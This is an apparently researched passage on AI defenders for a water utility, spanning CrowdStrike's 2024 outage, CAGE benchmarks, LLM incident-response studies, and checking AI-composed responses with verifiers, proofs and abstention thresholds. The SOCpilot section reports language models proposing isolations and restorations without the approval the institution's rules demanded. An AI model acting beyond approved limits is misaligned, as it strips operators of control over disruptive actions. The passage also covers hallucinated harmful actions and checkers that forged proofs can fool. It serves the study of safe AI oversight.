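CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of update. Sensor code goes out in full releases after extensive testing, including Microsoft's certification tests. Rapid Response Content, which CrowdStrike describes as configuration data rather than code, goes out much faster. It contains patterns of suspicious behaviour for the existing code to look for, and each set of patterns fills in a template whose fields are built into the sensor. The faulty update added patterns for recognising attacks rather than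 new responses, but a quick extension to a list of responses could fail in the same way.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Its definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the first patterns and all the tests, including the 12 automated cases, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor didn't have to read the missing value.

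On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new sets of patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had passed both sets because they matched the definition with 21 fields. The sensor's list held only 20 values, so when the sensor tried to read the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Many of these machines crashed each time they restarted, and the outage disrupted hospitals and airlines. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the Windows sensors were online again.

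On 25 July, CrowdStrike added the missing safeguard, a small check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. The check enforces this safety property for every pattern, including those not yet written. This is more reliable than relying on a validator to catch every bad pattern. CrowdStrike also began to test every new set of patterns in the sensor's own interpreter, rather than only the first set for each template.

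### Gradual release

CrowdStrike also introduced staged deployment, in which an update goes to a small group of machines first and spreads only if they keep working. The faulty patterns caused a crash the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, so deploying to a small group first would probably have revealed the problem quickly. If that group had been 1% of the 8.5 million machines, about 85,000 would have crashed.

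But the machines that wait for the update remain exposed to the attack it addresses. Suppose one update in 1,000 is faulty, a crash costs $500 per machine, and staging delays the update by five hours. If the first group always reveals a fault, staging saves each waiting machine an average of $500 / 1,000 = $0.50. A successful attack costs $5,000 per machine. The delay is then worthwhile unless the attack reaches more than

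$0.50 / (5 × $5,000) = 0.00002

of the machines per hour, or one in 50,000. Among 8.5 million machines, that is 170 an hour. (Apart from the number of machines, these figures are invented.) For a fast-spreading attack, it might be better to send the update to everyone at once, but the chance of a fault would probably also be higher if the authors had written it in a hurry.

CrowdStrike mistakenly based its checks on the kind of file it was sending. The patterns were only data, but the program that read them could crash the computer. **Supposedly limited content sent by a quick route needs checks strict enough for its possible effects.** The alternative is to limit those effects, as CrowdStrike did when it stopped the sensor from reading past the end of its list. The same applies to the utility's list of blocked addresses. Adding one address looks trivial, but if it belongs to the service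 that distant pumping stations use to report their pressure, the utility should check the entry as carefully as a command to the pumps.

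## How have AI defenders performed with fixed lists and with responses of their own?

Even a thoroughly checked list helps only if the AI picks the right response from it. When AI defenders with fixed lists failed in published tests, it was mostly because they chose badly, and few failures seemed to be due to a missing response. Defenders that compose their own responses have done fairly well, but mainly on logs of past attacks. None of these tests compares how the same defender handles the same new attacks with and without a list.

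### The CAGE challenges

Many experimental defenders use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. This takes too many trials to do on a real network. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) mentions a small network of virtual machines on which one practice attack took 20 to 30 minutes. A million 20-minute attacks, run one after another, would take 38 years. Researchers therefore train most defenders in much faster simulators.

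The CAGE challenges are public competitions for AI defenders. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the organisers write the attackers specifically for each challenge. The second challenge, CAGE-2, simulates a company with office computers, servers and an operational server that the attacker tries to disrupt. The defender can analyse a computer, remove malicious software from it, restore it to a known good state, or set up one of seven decoys, fake services that reveal an attacker who touches them. It can also monitor the whole network or do nothing.

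Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, count ten actions per computer and two for the whole network, so a defender with 100 computers would have 1,002 choices. But most of these are the same few kinds of action repeated on each computer. Hammar and colleagues criticise CAGE-2 as narrow because it has only around 20 attacker actions and countermeasures.

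A perfect score is zero. Each turn, the defender loses 0.1 points for a breached office computer, 1 for a breached server, and 10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. It also loses 1 point for restoring a computer, because this interrupts people's work. Of the two active attackers, B-line knows the network in advance and heads straight for its target, while Meander explores and takes over each part of the network before moving on. In some games the attacker does nothing, which penalises defenders that overreact.

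Wolk and colleagues give these total scores over games of 30, 50 and 100 turns:

| Defender | Total score |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | −3,112 |
| Acts at random | −2,016 |
| Uses only "restore", following a simple rule | −824 |
| Organisers' learned defender | −95 |
| Best defender by Wolk and colleagues (second place) | −57 |
| Competition winner | −55 |

A defender that uses one general response, restoring computers, avoids 74% of the penalty for doing nothing, while the best learned defenders avoid about 98%. By subtraction, about 166 of the 824 points the restoring defender lost came from games without an active attacker, presumably because it restored computers after false alarms.

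The list in CAGE-2 is therefore good enough for B-line and Meander. This is weak evidence about real attacks because the organisers wrote both the attackers and the list.

### Unfamiliar networks

Most researchers who test a defender in new conditions change the network and keep the same attacker. Wolk and colleagues altered the CAGE-2 network in three ways after training their defenders. When they swapped the roles of four office computers, the penalty of their best defender rose from 57 to 166 points. Swapping two servers raised it to 172, while adding new routes for the attacker raised it only to 71. A defender that only restored computers scored about the same as before.

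The learned defender did badly because its input was a row of binary digits, each describing one fact about one particular computer. It had learned what to do about each position in the row, but after the swap those positions described different computers. Its decoys also depended on the operating system, so the ones it had learned to use no longer worked.

The penalty tripled because the defender chose badly, although the list still contained actions that could have protected the network. The two networks with swapped computers had the same structure as the original apart from the labels, and Wolk and colleagues expected a defender trained on them to do about as well as before.

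Sandoval and colleagues reduced this problem by describing the network to the defender as a graph, a set of points with connections between them, so that it could apply what it had learned to networks of any size. On networks of other sizes, it did about as well as defenders trained specifically for those sizes, provided the networks had the same general structure. The attacker was always Meander.

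Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, also shortened the list. They used CAGE-4, in which five defenders each protect part of a larger network. Four of the parts have up to 16 computers and the fifth has up to 48. Their defender, TERLA, has five actions:

- do nothing
- check the least compromised computer for malware
- remove the intruder's access from the most compromised computer
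- re-image the most compromised computer, which means replacing its software with a clean copy
- set up a decoy on the most compromised computer.

A fixed rule then finds the computer that fits the description. TERLA's list would still have five entries if the network had 5,000 computers.

Doing nothing scored −6,650 on average, and ordinary learned defenders scored −2,825. Five separately trained TERLA defenders scored −2,773, which is practically the same because scores varied by about 900 points between games. One TERLA defender copied into all five parts scored −2,048. The TERLA defenders acted 6–7% of the time, while the ordinary ones acted about a third of the time.

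The shorter list did no measurable harm, but it may not have caused the improvement. Dudman and Bull also introduced a graph and changed how the defenders learned from their scores. Ordinary defenders given only the changes to scoring and timing scored −6,300, hardly better than doing nothing.

TERLA also gave up the ability to block traffic between parts of the network. The utility might consider that a serious loss, because such a block easily stops an intruder who can only reach the pumps through the office network. The test does not show how TERLA would handle an attack that only a block could stop. The network was also not really unfamiliar, since the copied defender had trained on the same five parts it later protected.

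### Unfamiliar attackers

Wolk and colleagues also tested their defenders on a slightly altered version of Meander. The original does not return to a computer it has already taken over, even if the defender has since driven it out. The altered version picks its targets at random, so it sometimes returns but also wastes turns attacking computers it already controls. These are the average scores over 100 turns:

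| Defender | Original Meander | Altered Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only "restore" | −192.6 | −175.2 |
| Five groups of learned defenders that vote | −19.5 | −26.8 |
| Single learned defender | −22.8 | −37.5 |
| Two-level learned defender | −57.9 | −42.1 |

The altered attacker is less efficient than the original, and the defender that only restores computers did better against it. Most of the learned defenders did worse because they had never seen an attacker return. The only learned defender that did not do worse used one level to choose an action and another to choose a computer. It had been the weakest against the original attacker, perhaps because it had adapted less closely to that attacker.

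The learned defenders still did far better than the one that only restored computers. But Wolk and colleagues changed just one behaviour of a known attacker, and they warn that an untested strategy might do much more damage.

Other researchers trained a defender against one CAGE-2 attacker and tested it against the other. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025), a defender trained only on Meander scored −15.9 against B-line, while one trained only on B-line scored −20.8 against Meander. The second result varied nearly three times as much, so the difference may be due to chance. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that a defender trained only on Meander did slightly worse against Meander than one trained on both attackers, so training on more than one attacker may help even against one the defender already knows.

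Unlike a scripted attacker, a real one might look for the defender's weaknesses. *Trident* (2026) describes a language model that writes attack strategies as programs and learns from how well they work against a live defender. The model systematically beat leading defenders in CAGE-4 and another simulator, CyberWheel, by finding sequences of actions that the usual scripted attackers had missed. *Trident* attributes these defeats to weaknesses in what the defenders had learned. An attacker can therefore exploit predictable choices even when the defender's list of responses has no gap.

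These results mean that a score against B-line and Meander probably overstates how well a defender would do in practice. The simulators also limit the attacker to the kinds of harm their programmers included, so no attacker in CAGE-2 could, for example, raise the pressure in a water main.

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) introduces a generator for CAGE-2 networks of different sizes, along with attackers that pursue different targets. The larger networks contain more critical computers, which makes lasting damage more likely. A poor score on a large network may therefore reflect a harder task rather than poor adaptation by the defender.

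### Five actions and 200 real incidents

For *SOCpilot*, Barbieri and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 descriptions of 200 real, closed incidents from one financial institution's security operations centre, the team that investigates and responds to alarms. They also gave the models the five actions on which the utility's list is based. The models proposed plans for an analyst to review and could not carry out any actions themselves.

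Each model planned a response to every incident twice, once without the institution's rules and once with them in its instructions. A separate program, the verifier, then checked the resulting 800 plans against fixed rules. These rules required collecting evidence before restoring a computer, getting approval for isolating or restoring one, and isolating a computer in response to one specific pattern of attack. The verifier found violations only of the approval rules.

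| Model | Plans that broke a rule, without the rules in the instructions | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Neither model proposed anything outside the list, but the list did not make them use its responses properly. Claude did much worse when told the rules, mainly because it proposed far more restorations without approval. Barbieri and colleagues did not establish why, but the rules mention restoration by name, which may have suggested it to the model. Newer models may behave quite differently, but the utility would be unwise to rely on written instructions without testing them on the model it uses.

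The verifier removed 466 unapproved actions, of which 431 were restorations and 35 were isolations. The plans had covered 74–81% of the actions in the analysts' records, depending on the model and instructions, and the removals did not reduce this coverage. (Coverage here means agreement with the analysts, not the set of attacks that a list can handle.)

This result is weaker than it sounds, because agreement with the analysts' records could not have fallen. The verifier removed only actions that were missing from those records. None of the recorded tasks counted as a restoration, and the analysts had not carried out any of the 35 isolations. The study also had no way to show whether any of the restorations would have been useful.

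The analysts' own plans broke no rules, but this comparison is also weak. Barbieri and colleagues had no access to the institution's approval logs, so they inferred approval for the analysts' isolations from their own translation of recorded tasks into actions. They did not assume approval when a model proposed an isolation that the analysts had not made.

Across the 800 plans, the models left out the analysts' password resets 515 times, or in at least two-thirds of cases. Resetting a password was on the list and needed no approval. Some of the resets may have been routine steps that made little difference, since the analysts recorded 191 of them for 200 incidents. But if they were necessary, the models failed to use a suitable response that was available.

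### Did the five actions suffice?

Barbieri and colleagues also checked the list for gaps by translating all 1,147 of the analysts' recorded tasks into the five listed actions. They found no need for a sixth. The analysts had used only three: collecting evidence, isolating computers and resetting passwords.

This audit might not have been able to find a gap, for two reasons. The researchers selected only incidents whose recorded tasks they could translate into actions by fixed rules, so an incident that needed something unusual may never have entered the collection. They also translated tasks by keywords, and about half of the matches depended on a single keyword. Two-thirds of all tasks ended up under "collect evidence", which is broad enough to hide many different activities.

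Even a perfect audit would apply only to one financial institution's incidents, none of which involved an attempt to lower the pressure in a water main. The same researchers defined 14 candidate actions in a separate check of their verifier, so they evidently did not regard five as a complete set for every purpose.

Nobody carried out the models' plans. The study measured only whether the plans followed rules and resembled the analysts' work, so it cannot show whether the models' plans or the analysts' work would have stopped an intruder.

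### A model that writes its own responses

Hammar and colleagues built their model, which composes its own responses, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns during training. The full version has 671 billion. They trained the smaller model on 68,000 examples of incidents and good answers. They made 500 of these from attacks on their own test network and had two larger models generate the rest.

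Before starting, the system searches outside sources for information about anything it recognises in the logs, such as the identifier of a known flaw. At each step of an incident, the trained model writes three possible actions, predicts how the recovery would continue after each, and selects the one with the shortest predicted recovery.

The researchers tested the system on logs from 25 incidents in four published collections, plus five false alarms. Recovery had six stages:

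- stop the attack from spreading
- determine its extent
- preserve the evidence
- remove the attacker
- prevent a repetition
- restore the service.

The "recovery time" was the number of actions needed to complete all six, plus one for each action that included unnecessary steps. The researchers judged the actions against reference answers and counted failed recoveries separately.

| Model | Average recovery time | Failed recoveries |
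|---|---|---|
| Hammar and colleagues' system | 13.5 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.2 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (full version) | 17.1 | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.3 | 4.2% |

The system's recovery time was 22% shorter than o3's and 17% shorter than that of Gemini 2.5, the best of the other models. All of them could compose their own responses, so this comparison shows the value of training and planning, but not whether a fixed list would have been worse.

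The score also ignores how long each action takes. In the reference answer to one ransomware incident, responders disconnect the infected server and block the address it contacts, look for other infected computers, copy the hard drive as evidence, wipe it, replace an obsolete version of Windows on every server, and restore the data from a backup. Pulling out a network cable and replacing the operating system on every server each count as one step, although the second could take weeks.

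Most of this answer would fit the utility's five actions. Looking for other infected computers is detection, so the only response missing from the list is replacing Windows, for which OpenC2 already has the action "update". In this example, a slightly longer list would work almost as well as letting the AI compose its own response.

A good argument for composition from Hammar and colleagues is that their model adapts its instructions to the particular system. Where a playbook may tell a technician to contain the infection, the model's instructions specify the server and the address to block. The utility could get some of this benefit by letting its AI fill in the details of a listed action. But a model that can write whole procedures could also write instructions for carrying out that action on an unusual machine.

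### What the model needs to know

Composing its own responses seems to help a defender most when it has information about the attack. In the earlier example of the 2021 flaw in the software component Log4j, the model was free to write anything, but without up-to-date information it fell back on isolation, which nearly every fixed list contains.

The measured benefit of retrieving outside information was modest. Without it, the average recovery time rose from 13.5 to 14.7 and failed recoveries rose from 3.0% to 4.1%. Leaving out the planning raised the recovery time to 20.9, and leaving out the special training raised it to 25.7. However, the incidents came from collections published between 2014 and 2024, so the model's training data may already have covered most of the attacks. Retrieval should help more with flaws described only recently, though it can do little about undiscovered ones.

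Retrieval helped another system more. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba and Nath, 2026), a survey of tools for police officers who are first to arrive after a cybercrime, describes teams of AI agents that could look up outside information when an investigation was uncertain or a procedure failed. Retrieval raised the teams' success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points. Its benefit thus appears to vary greatly with the task.

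### Useless and harmful responses

A model may also invent responses that sound plausible but do not work. Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it makes no progress towards recovery. They proved that their planning method never chooses a hallucinated action over a useful one if

δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

and the method runs enough simulations. Here δ is the smallest amount by which any useful action shortens the expected recovery. The error in the model's predictions is η, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2. ‖J‖ is the longest expected recovery from any stage, and ‖J̃‖ is the model's own estimate of it.

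If both recovery times are 13 steps and every useful action saves at least one step, η must be smaller than 1 / (2 × 13 × 14) = 1/364, or about 0.003. The model would have to predict the effects of its actions almost perfectly, which seems unlikely for a new attack. In the experiments, hallucinations became rarer as the model considered more candidates, but more slowly than the theory predicts. Hammar and colleagues conclude that the conditions probably did not fully hold, partly because they ran only three simulations per candidate.

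The proof also requires at least one of the three candidates to be useful. The same model generates all three, so an error about a new attack may well appear in each of them. The chance that all three are useless could therefore be higher than 0.8% (0.2³), which is what it would be if each had an independent 20% chance of being hallucinated.

A hallucinated action is useless, but an action that locks out the intruder and also cuts off the town's water would be a more serious problem for the utility. It may not count as hallucinated, because it makes progress on stopping the attack. Hammar and colleagues recommend that in most cases a person check the model's responses before carrying them out.

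### The missing comparison

Hammar and colleagues also provide the closest thing to a direct comparison. In two simulated incidents, one of them a version of CAGE-2 without decoys, they compared their language model, which composed its own responses, with a reinforcement-learning defender that used a fixed list. The two defenders took similar times to recover and failed about equally often, but the language model wasted fewer actions in CAGE-2. The reinforcement-learning defender needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each incident, while the language model needed none.

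These results do not show what difference the list made, because the defenders also differed in design, training data and general knowledge. The defender with the list had practised on the incident used in the test, and neither defender faced an attack that was new to the simulation's designers.

A better experiment would compare two versions of one language model, identical except that one could use only listed responses. People who had not seen the list or the training data would design the attacks. Both versions would get the same information and time. Whenever the version with the list failed, the researchers would check whether any listed response could have worked.

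The experiment would also need real or virtual machines. A simulator calculates only the effects its programmers included, so a new response might do nothing in it even if it would work in reality. The researchers should record damage to services and evidence as well as the time to recovery. Sleeba and Nath found that existing benchmarks do not adequately test whether an AI's advice preserves evidence.

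A test also needs enough attacks to be likely to include some that the list doesn't cover. If one new attack in 20 is of this kind, a test with 25 attacks has a 28% chance of including none (0.95^25), while a test with 60 has about a 5% chance. Running each of 60 attacks ten times against both versions would take 1,200 runs. At 30 minutes each, that is 600 hours, or 25 days on a single virtual network. Testing a defender this way is quite feasible, although training one would take decades.

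## Can a newly composed response be verified before it is used?

When an AI composes its own responses, nobody can check them all before an attack, because nobody yet knows what it will write. But a checker can examine each response before it runs. Barbieri and colleagues used a program to check each new plan against a few fixed rules. A proof can establish much more than such rules, but it takes time, and a checker may reject a safe response.

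### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, seems to rule out a general checker for newly composed responses. The theorem concerns what programs do, such as "never sets the pump pressure above the limit", not how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

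No program can perfectly check whether other programs will keep to the utility's pressure limit. Suppose one could. An instruction that sets the pressure too high could be added to the end of any calculation that sends no commands to the pumps. The combined program would break the limit if and only if the calculation finished, so the checker could determine whether any calculation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for all calculations.

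Rice's theorem allows a checker that accepts only programs it can prove safe and rejects everything else. Such a checker might accept only programs without loops in which every pressure setting is a fixed number below the limit. It never accepts a dangerous program, but it rejects many safe ones, such as a program that calculates a suitable setting from the sensor readings. The theorem implies that any checker that always gives an answer and never accepts a dangerous program must reject some safe ones, although a better checker rejects fewer.

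These rejections reduce the advantage of open composition. If the checker rejects the only program that would have lowered the pressure, the utility is as badly off as it would be with a fixed list that lacked a working response. Composition therefore adds coverage only through responses that work and are simple enough for the checker to prove safe in time.

The theorem strictly applies only to programs with unlimited memory. In principle, one could check a real computer by going through all its possible states, but one kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 of them, a number with 2,467 digits. Restricting the language is more practical. If the AI may use only the five primitives, each at most once and with one computer, account and address, a checker can go through all 325 possible sequences.

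### Code that comes with a proof

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), used this difference to let a computer run code from a source that its owner does not trust. The owner publishes a safety policy, which sets out what the code may do and what must be true when it starts and ends. Whoever writes the code must supply a proof that it follows the policy, and a small program on the owner's computer checks the proof. Since the owner doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the code, it could be written by an AI that sometimes makes things up.

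Suppose the utility's policy requires every pressure setting to be between 2 and 6 bar. During an attack, the AI writes a short program that repeatedly lowers the setting by 0.5 bar while the measured pressure is above 5 bar and the setting is at least 2.5 bar.

Nobody knows how many times the program will repeat this step, so the proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first repetition and remains true after each one. Here the invariant is "the setting is between 2 and 6 bar". The policy guarantees that this is true at the start. Each repetition turns a setting between 2.5 and 6 into one between 2 and 5.5, so the invariant stays true however long the program runs.

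If the AI had left out the condition about 2.5 bar, a setting of 2.2 could become 1.7. The proof would fail, and the checker would reject the program. Necula points out that authors can add conditions like this one to make a proof easier.

The checker uses the code and the policy to work out what the proof has to establish, so the AI could not pass the check with a valid proof of something else. If someone alters the program on its way to the pumps, either the check fails or the altered program also satisfies the policy. The utility still has to trust the policy and the checker, but the checker can be small. According to Necula, a simple version of its central part takes only a couple of pages of code.

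Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages to pass to an application. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then needed no safety checks while it ran. This made the filters about ten times faster than equivalent ones written in a standard packet-filter language, which the computer had to interpret as it ran them.

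Finding the proofs was harder than checking them. Necula used a simple automatic prover for short programs and doubted that it would work for programs of realistic size. One difficulty is that somebody must find the loop invariants. He expected more from compilers that would produce a proof while translating a program. A defender that composes its response during an attack must also find the proof then. Being able to check the proof in 3 milliseconds is little help if finding it takes an hour, although a program of a few lines should need far less time.

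### New programs in the Linux kernel

Linux already checks some newly written programs before it runs them. Its eBPF system lets users add small programs to the running kernel, for example to process network traffic. The eBPF verifier must first establish that each program uses memory safely and always finishes. It normally does this without a proof from the program's author.

It can do so because the rules are strict. According to *SafeBPF* (2024), the verifier first rejects programs that have unbounded loops or unreachable instructions, or that exceed 4,096 instructions for ordinary users or one million for privileged ones. It then simulates the program instruction by instruction, tracking what each stored value could be.

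*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records, one after the other, into 800 bytes of memory. The first can be up to 800 bytes long, and the second can use only the space that is left, so together they never exceed 800 bytes. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each value. It calculates that the second record starts somewhere between byte 0 and byte 800 and is up to 800 bytes long. It then adds the two maximums and rejects the program because it might write as far as byte 1,600.

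Such rejections cause developers a lot of work. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects made to get past the verifier. The original program was safe in every case. In 27 of the cases, the developers had to split a large program into smaller ones.

A verifier can reject a correct program because of the compiler's settings. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives an example with two very short functions, which the verifier rejects when the compiler's optimisations are off. An AI could try many versions of a program quickly, but the error messages would not help it much because they show the instruction where the verifier stopped rather than the earlier one where the problem arose.

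Two research projects have combined the verifier with Necula's idea so that it can accept some of these programs. When the verifier can't establish that an instruction is safe, it writes down the dangerous case as a logical formula, and software outside the kernel supplies a proof that this case is impossible. For the program with 800 bytes of memory, the proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. Cai and colleagues report that the two projects let the verifier accept thousands of safe programs it had previously rejected.

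### Errors in the checker

A checker is itself a program, so it can have errors. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that any logical error in the verifier may let unsafe programs into the kernel, and that the verifier's size and frequent changes make it increasingly hard to keep correct. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) cites one such error, a known vulnerability in how the verifier tracked the limits of stored values.

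Cai and colleagues found 13 more errors in the roughly 5,000-line checker for the additional proofs. Some of its mathematical rules were wrong. It also accepted certain kinds of proof step without checking them, including one of the 33 steps in the example. Cai and colleagues showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program accepted. Unlike a mistake in a single response, a mistake in the checker may let through any number of faulty responses.

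They therefore wrote a new checker, Keel, and proved that it accepts a proof only if the dangerous case is impossible. In their tests, Keel accepted every real proof that the old checker had accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected. Keel was also 1.3 times as fast overall. But its users still have to trust the original verifier, which writes the formulas, and the compiler that translates Keel.

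### Safe but useless

Like the proof about chlorine, Necula's method and the eBPF verifier don't establish that a response will stop the attack. The eBPF verifier could even accept a filter that drops every message from the pumping stations, because it can still use memory safely and finish quickly. To prevent this, the utility would have to include "keep the pumping stations connected" in its safety policy.

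The program that lowers the pressure setting has a similar weakness. Its own commands provably stay between 2 and 6 bar, but an intruder may raise the setting again after each step. To prove that the pressure will fall, the utility must assume that the intruder's commands no longer reach the pumps. The AI can make this assumption true by first blocking those commands, if it has an action for that, so a response may be provable only as part of a sequence.

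### Building a response from verified parts

The utility's engineers can do most of the proving for such sequences in advance. They prove that each action, if its precondition is true, leads to a guaranteed result without anything dangerous happening on the way. During an attack, the AI may put the actions in any order in which each guaranteed result meets the precondition of the next action, and the whole sequence will be safe without a new proof.

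Five actions form 25 ordered pairs, counting an action followed by itself. If the targets stay the same, comparing these 25 pairs is enough to verify any permitted ten-step sequence, out of 9,765,625 possible ones. However, each action's guaranteed result has to include everything that later actions rely on. Suppose the AI collects evidence from a computer, isolates it and then restores it, and the precondition for restoring is that the evidence is safe. The guarantee for isolation must then include that the evidence stays intact, or the checker will reject a harmless sequence.

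Majumdar and Tedrake built a system like this for robots in *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016). For each manoeuvre of a small aircraft, they calculated in advance a "funnel", the range of positions, speeds and angles within which the aircraft is certain to stay during the manoeuvre, as long as the wind stays within set limits. One manoeuvre may follow another if the outlet of the first funnel lies entirely inside the inlet of the second.

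Suppose manoeuvre A ends with the aircraft tilted by at most 5 degrees, and manoeuvre B works from any tilt up to 10 degrees. B may follow A. But if B can end with a tilt of 8 degrees and A needs a tilt of 5 degrees or less to start, A may not follow B, even if this would usually work. (The angles are invented.)

The library of funnels is finite, but the aircraft can use it in places nobody planned for. Because the aircraft handles the same way everywhere, it can shift a funnel to its current position and check whether the funnel avoids the obstacles there. Majumdar and Tedrake demonstrated this with a small plane that flew past obstacles at about 12 miles per hour. They note that if no manoeuvre is certain to succeed, a robot that can hover may be safer abandoning its task and hovering.

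These guarantees hold only within the assumed limits for the wind, and a network intruder can break such assumptions deliberately.

### Two safe actions that are unsafe together

Suppose the utility's pumps have a main controller and a backup that takes over immediately if the main one drops out. At least one must be running and connected at all times. The engineers have proved that each of these actions is safe on its own:

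| Action | Precondition | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the main controller | The backup is running | The backup runs the pumps alone |
| Restore the backup, which takes 20 minutes | The main controller is running and connected | Both controllers are available |

An intruder has got into the main controller, and the AI suspects that the backup has a problem too. Both controllers are still running, so both preconditions are true. If the AI starts both actions at once, it cuts off the main controller while the backup is out of service, leaving nothing to control the pumps for 20 minutes. Both proofs are correct, but each assumes that the other controller stays available.

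Taking one action at a time avoids this. Once the AI has isolated the main controller, the precondition for restoring the backup is false, so the checker rejects the restore. The AI can instead restore the backup, wait 20 minutes, and then isolate the main controller.

Actions can also run at the same time if the checker reserves whatever each one relies on. During the restoration, it would block any command to disconnect the main controller, whether from the AI or a technician. But it couldn't stop the intruder from shutting that controller down in those 20 minutes. The safe order therefore depends on the intruder leaving the pumps alone, which is a poor assumption during an attack. The utility could avoid relying on that assumption by having a third controller or staff who can run the pumps by hand.

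### Acting only when predictions agree

Proofs require a model of the system, and many organisations have none for their office networks. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, propose a statistical check that works without such a model. As in their earlier system, a language model predicts the recovery time after each of several candidate actions. But if the predictions differ too much, the new system takes none of the actions and seeks more information or help.

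With three candidates, as in the experiments, the consistency score is

exp(−0.3 × S),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and their average. Suppose the predictions are 10, 12 and 11 more steps. The average is 11, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, and the score is exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. Identical predictions score 1, and wildly different ones score almost 0.

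The system acted only if the score was above 0.9. Predictions of 10, 10 and 11 score just 0.82, so if the model predicts whole steps, all three predictions must be the same for the system to act. The candidates themselves may still be quite different, because the score compares only the predicted times.

When the system abstains, it obtains feedback on the action it would otherwise have chosen, and the model uses this feedback to write new candidate actions. The feedback may come from an expert or from a trial in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network. Such a trial cannot prove that an action is safe, because a twin of the utility's office network would not show that the action stops the pumps. In the experiments, the feedback was a written explanation of why the action was effective or not.

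Hammar and colleagues proved that setting the threshold from calibration cases can limit the risk of acting on a hallucinated action, meaning an action that doesn't shorten the expected recovery. The calibration cases are examples where the model would have chosen a hallucinated action. With 100 such cases and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 96th lowest of their scores. If a new case of this kind resembles the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of acting is 5/101, just under 5%.

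A limit of 5% needs at least 19 calibration cases. With 19, the threshold is the highest of their scores, and a new case has a one in 20 chance of exceeding it. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 cases. With fewer cases than the limit requires, the system would always have to abstain.

This result means that the system acts on at most 5% of hallucinated choices, but the share of its actions that are hallucinated can be higher. Suppose the system makes 1,000 choices, of which 200 are hallucinated. If it acts on 10 of those, the most the limit allows, and on half of the 800 useful choices, 10 of its 410 actions are hallucinated, or 2.4%. Now suppose an unfamiliar attack raises the number of hallucinated choices to 900. The system could then act on 45 of them and on 50 of the 100 useful ones, so almost half of its actions would be hallucinated even though the 5% limit still holds.

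The limit may also fail for a new attack, because the proof assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If the model misunderstands the attack in the same way three times, its predictions may agree perfectly. The limit also applies to only one set of candidates, while the system keeps writing new sets until one passes. If each hallucinated set has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in ten attempts is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). This assumes that every set is hallucinated, the feedback doesn't help and the attempts are independent.

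As in Hammar and colleagues' earlier work, an action can be harmful without counting as hallucinated. Shutting down an unrelated server counts as hallucinated because somebody has to repair the disruption, but cutting off the town's water to stop the intruder might not. Hammar and colleagues say that users can add requirements to the consistency check, such as keeping a service available, and the water utility would need to do so.

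They tested the system on 25 incidents from the same four collections as their earlier work. Abstention reduced the rate of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of these requests were unnecessary. Recovery took an average of 12.0 actions, compared with 16.2 for the best of the other models. However, the other models apparently received no feedback on their actions, which may explain part of the difference.

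### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally described a more ambitious use of proofs in its Safeguarded AI programme. It wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The aim was to give AI the kind of numerical safety guarantees that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

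ARIA has since changed the programme because, as its director Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), AI advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for building models and for writing and checking proofs, and is concentrating on cybersecurity first. In May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some left for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027. It is therefore a source of future tools for a water utility, but it has no gatekeeper ready to install.

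Ammann wants the tools to be able to express limits on an action's risk relative to the risk of doing nothing. This would suit a water utility under attack. An action with a 2% chance of cutting off the water looks unacceptable on an ordinary day, but not when doing nothing carries a 10% chance.

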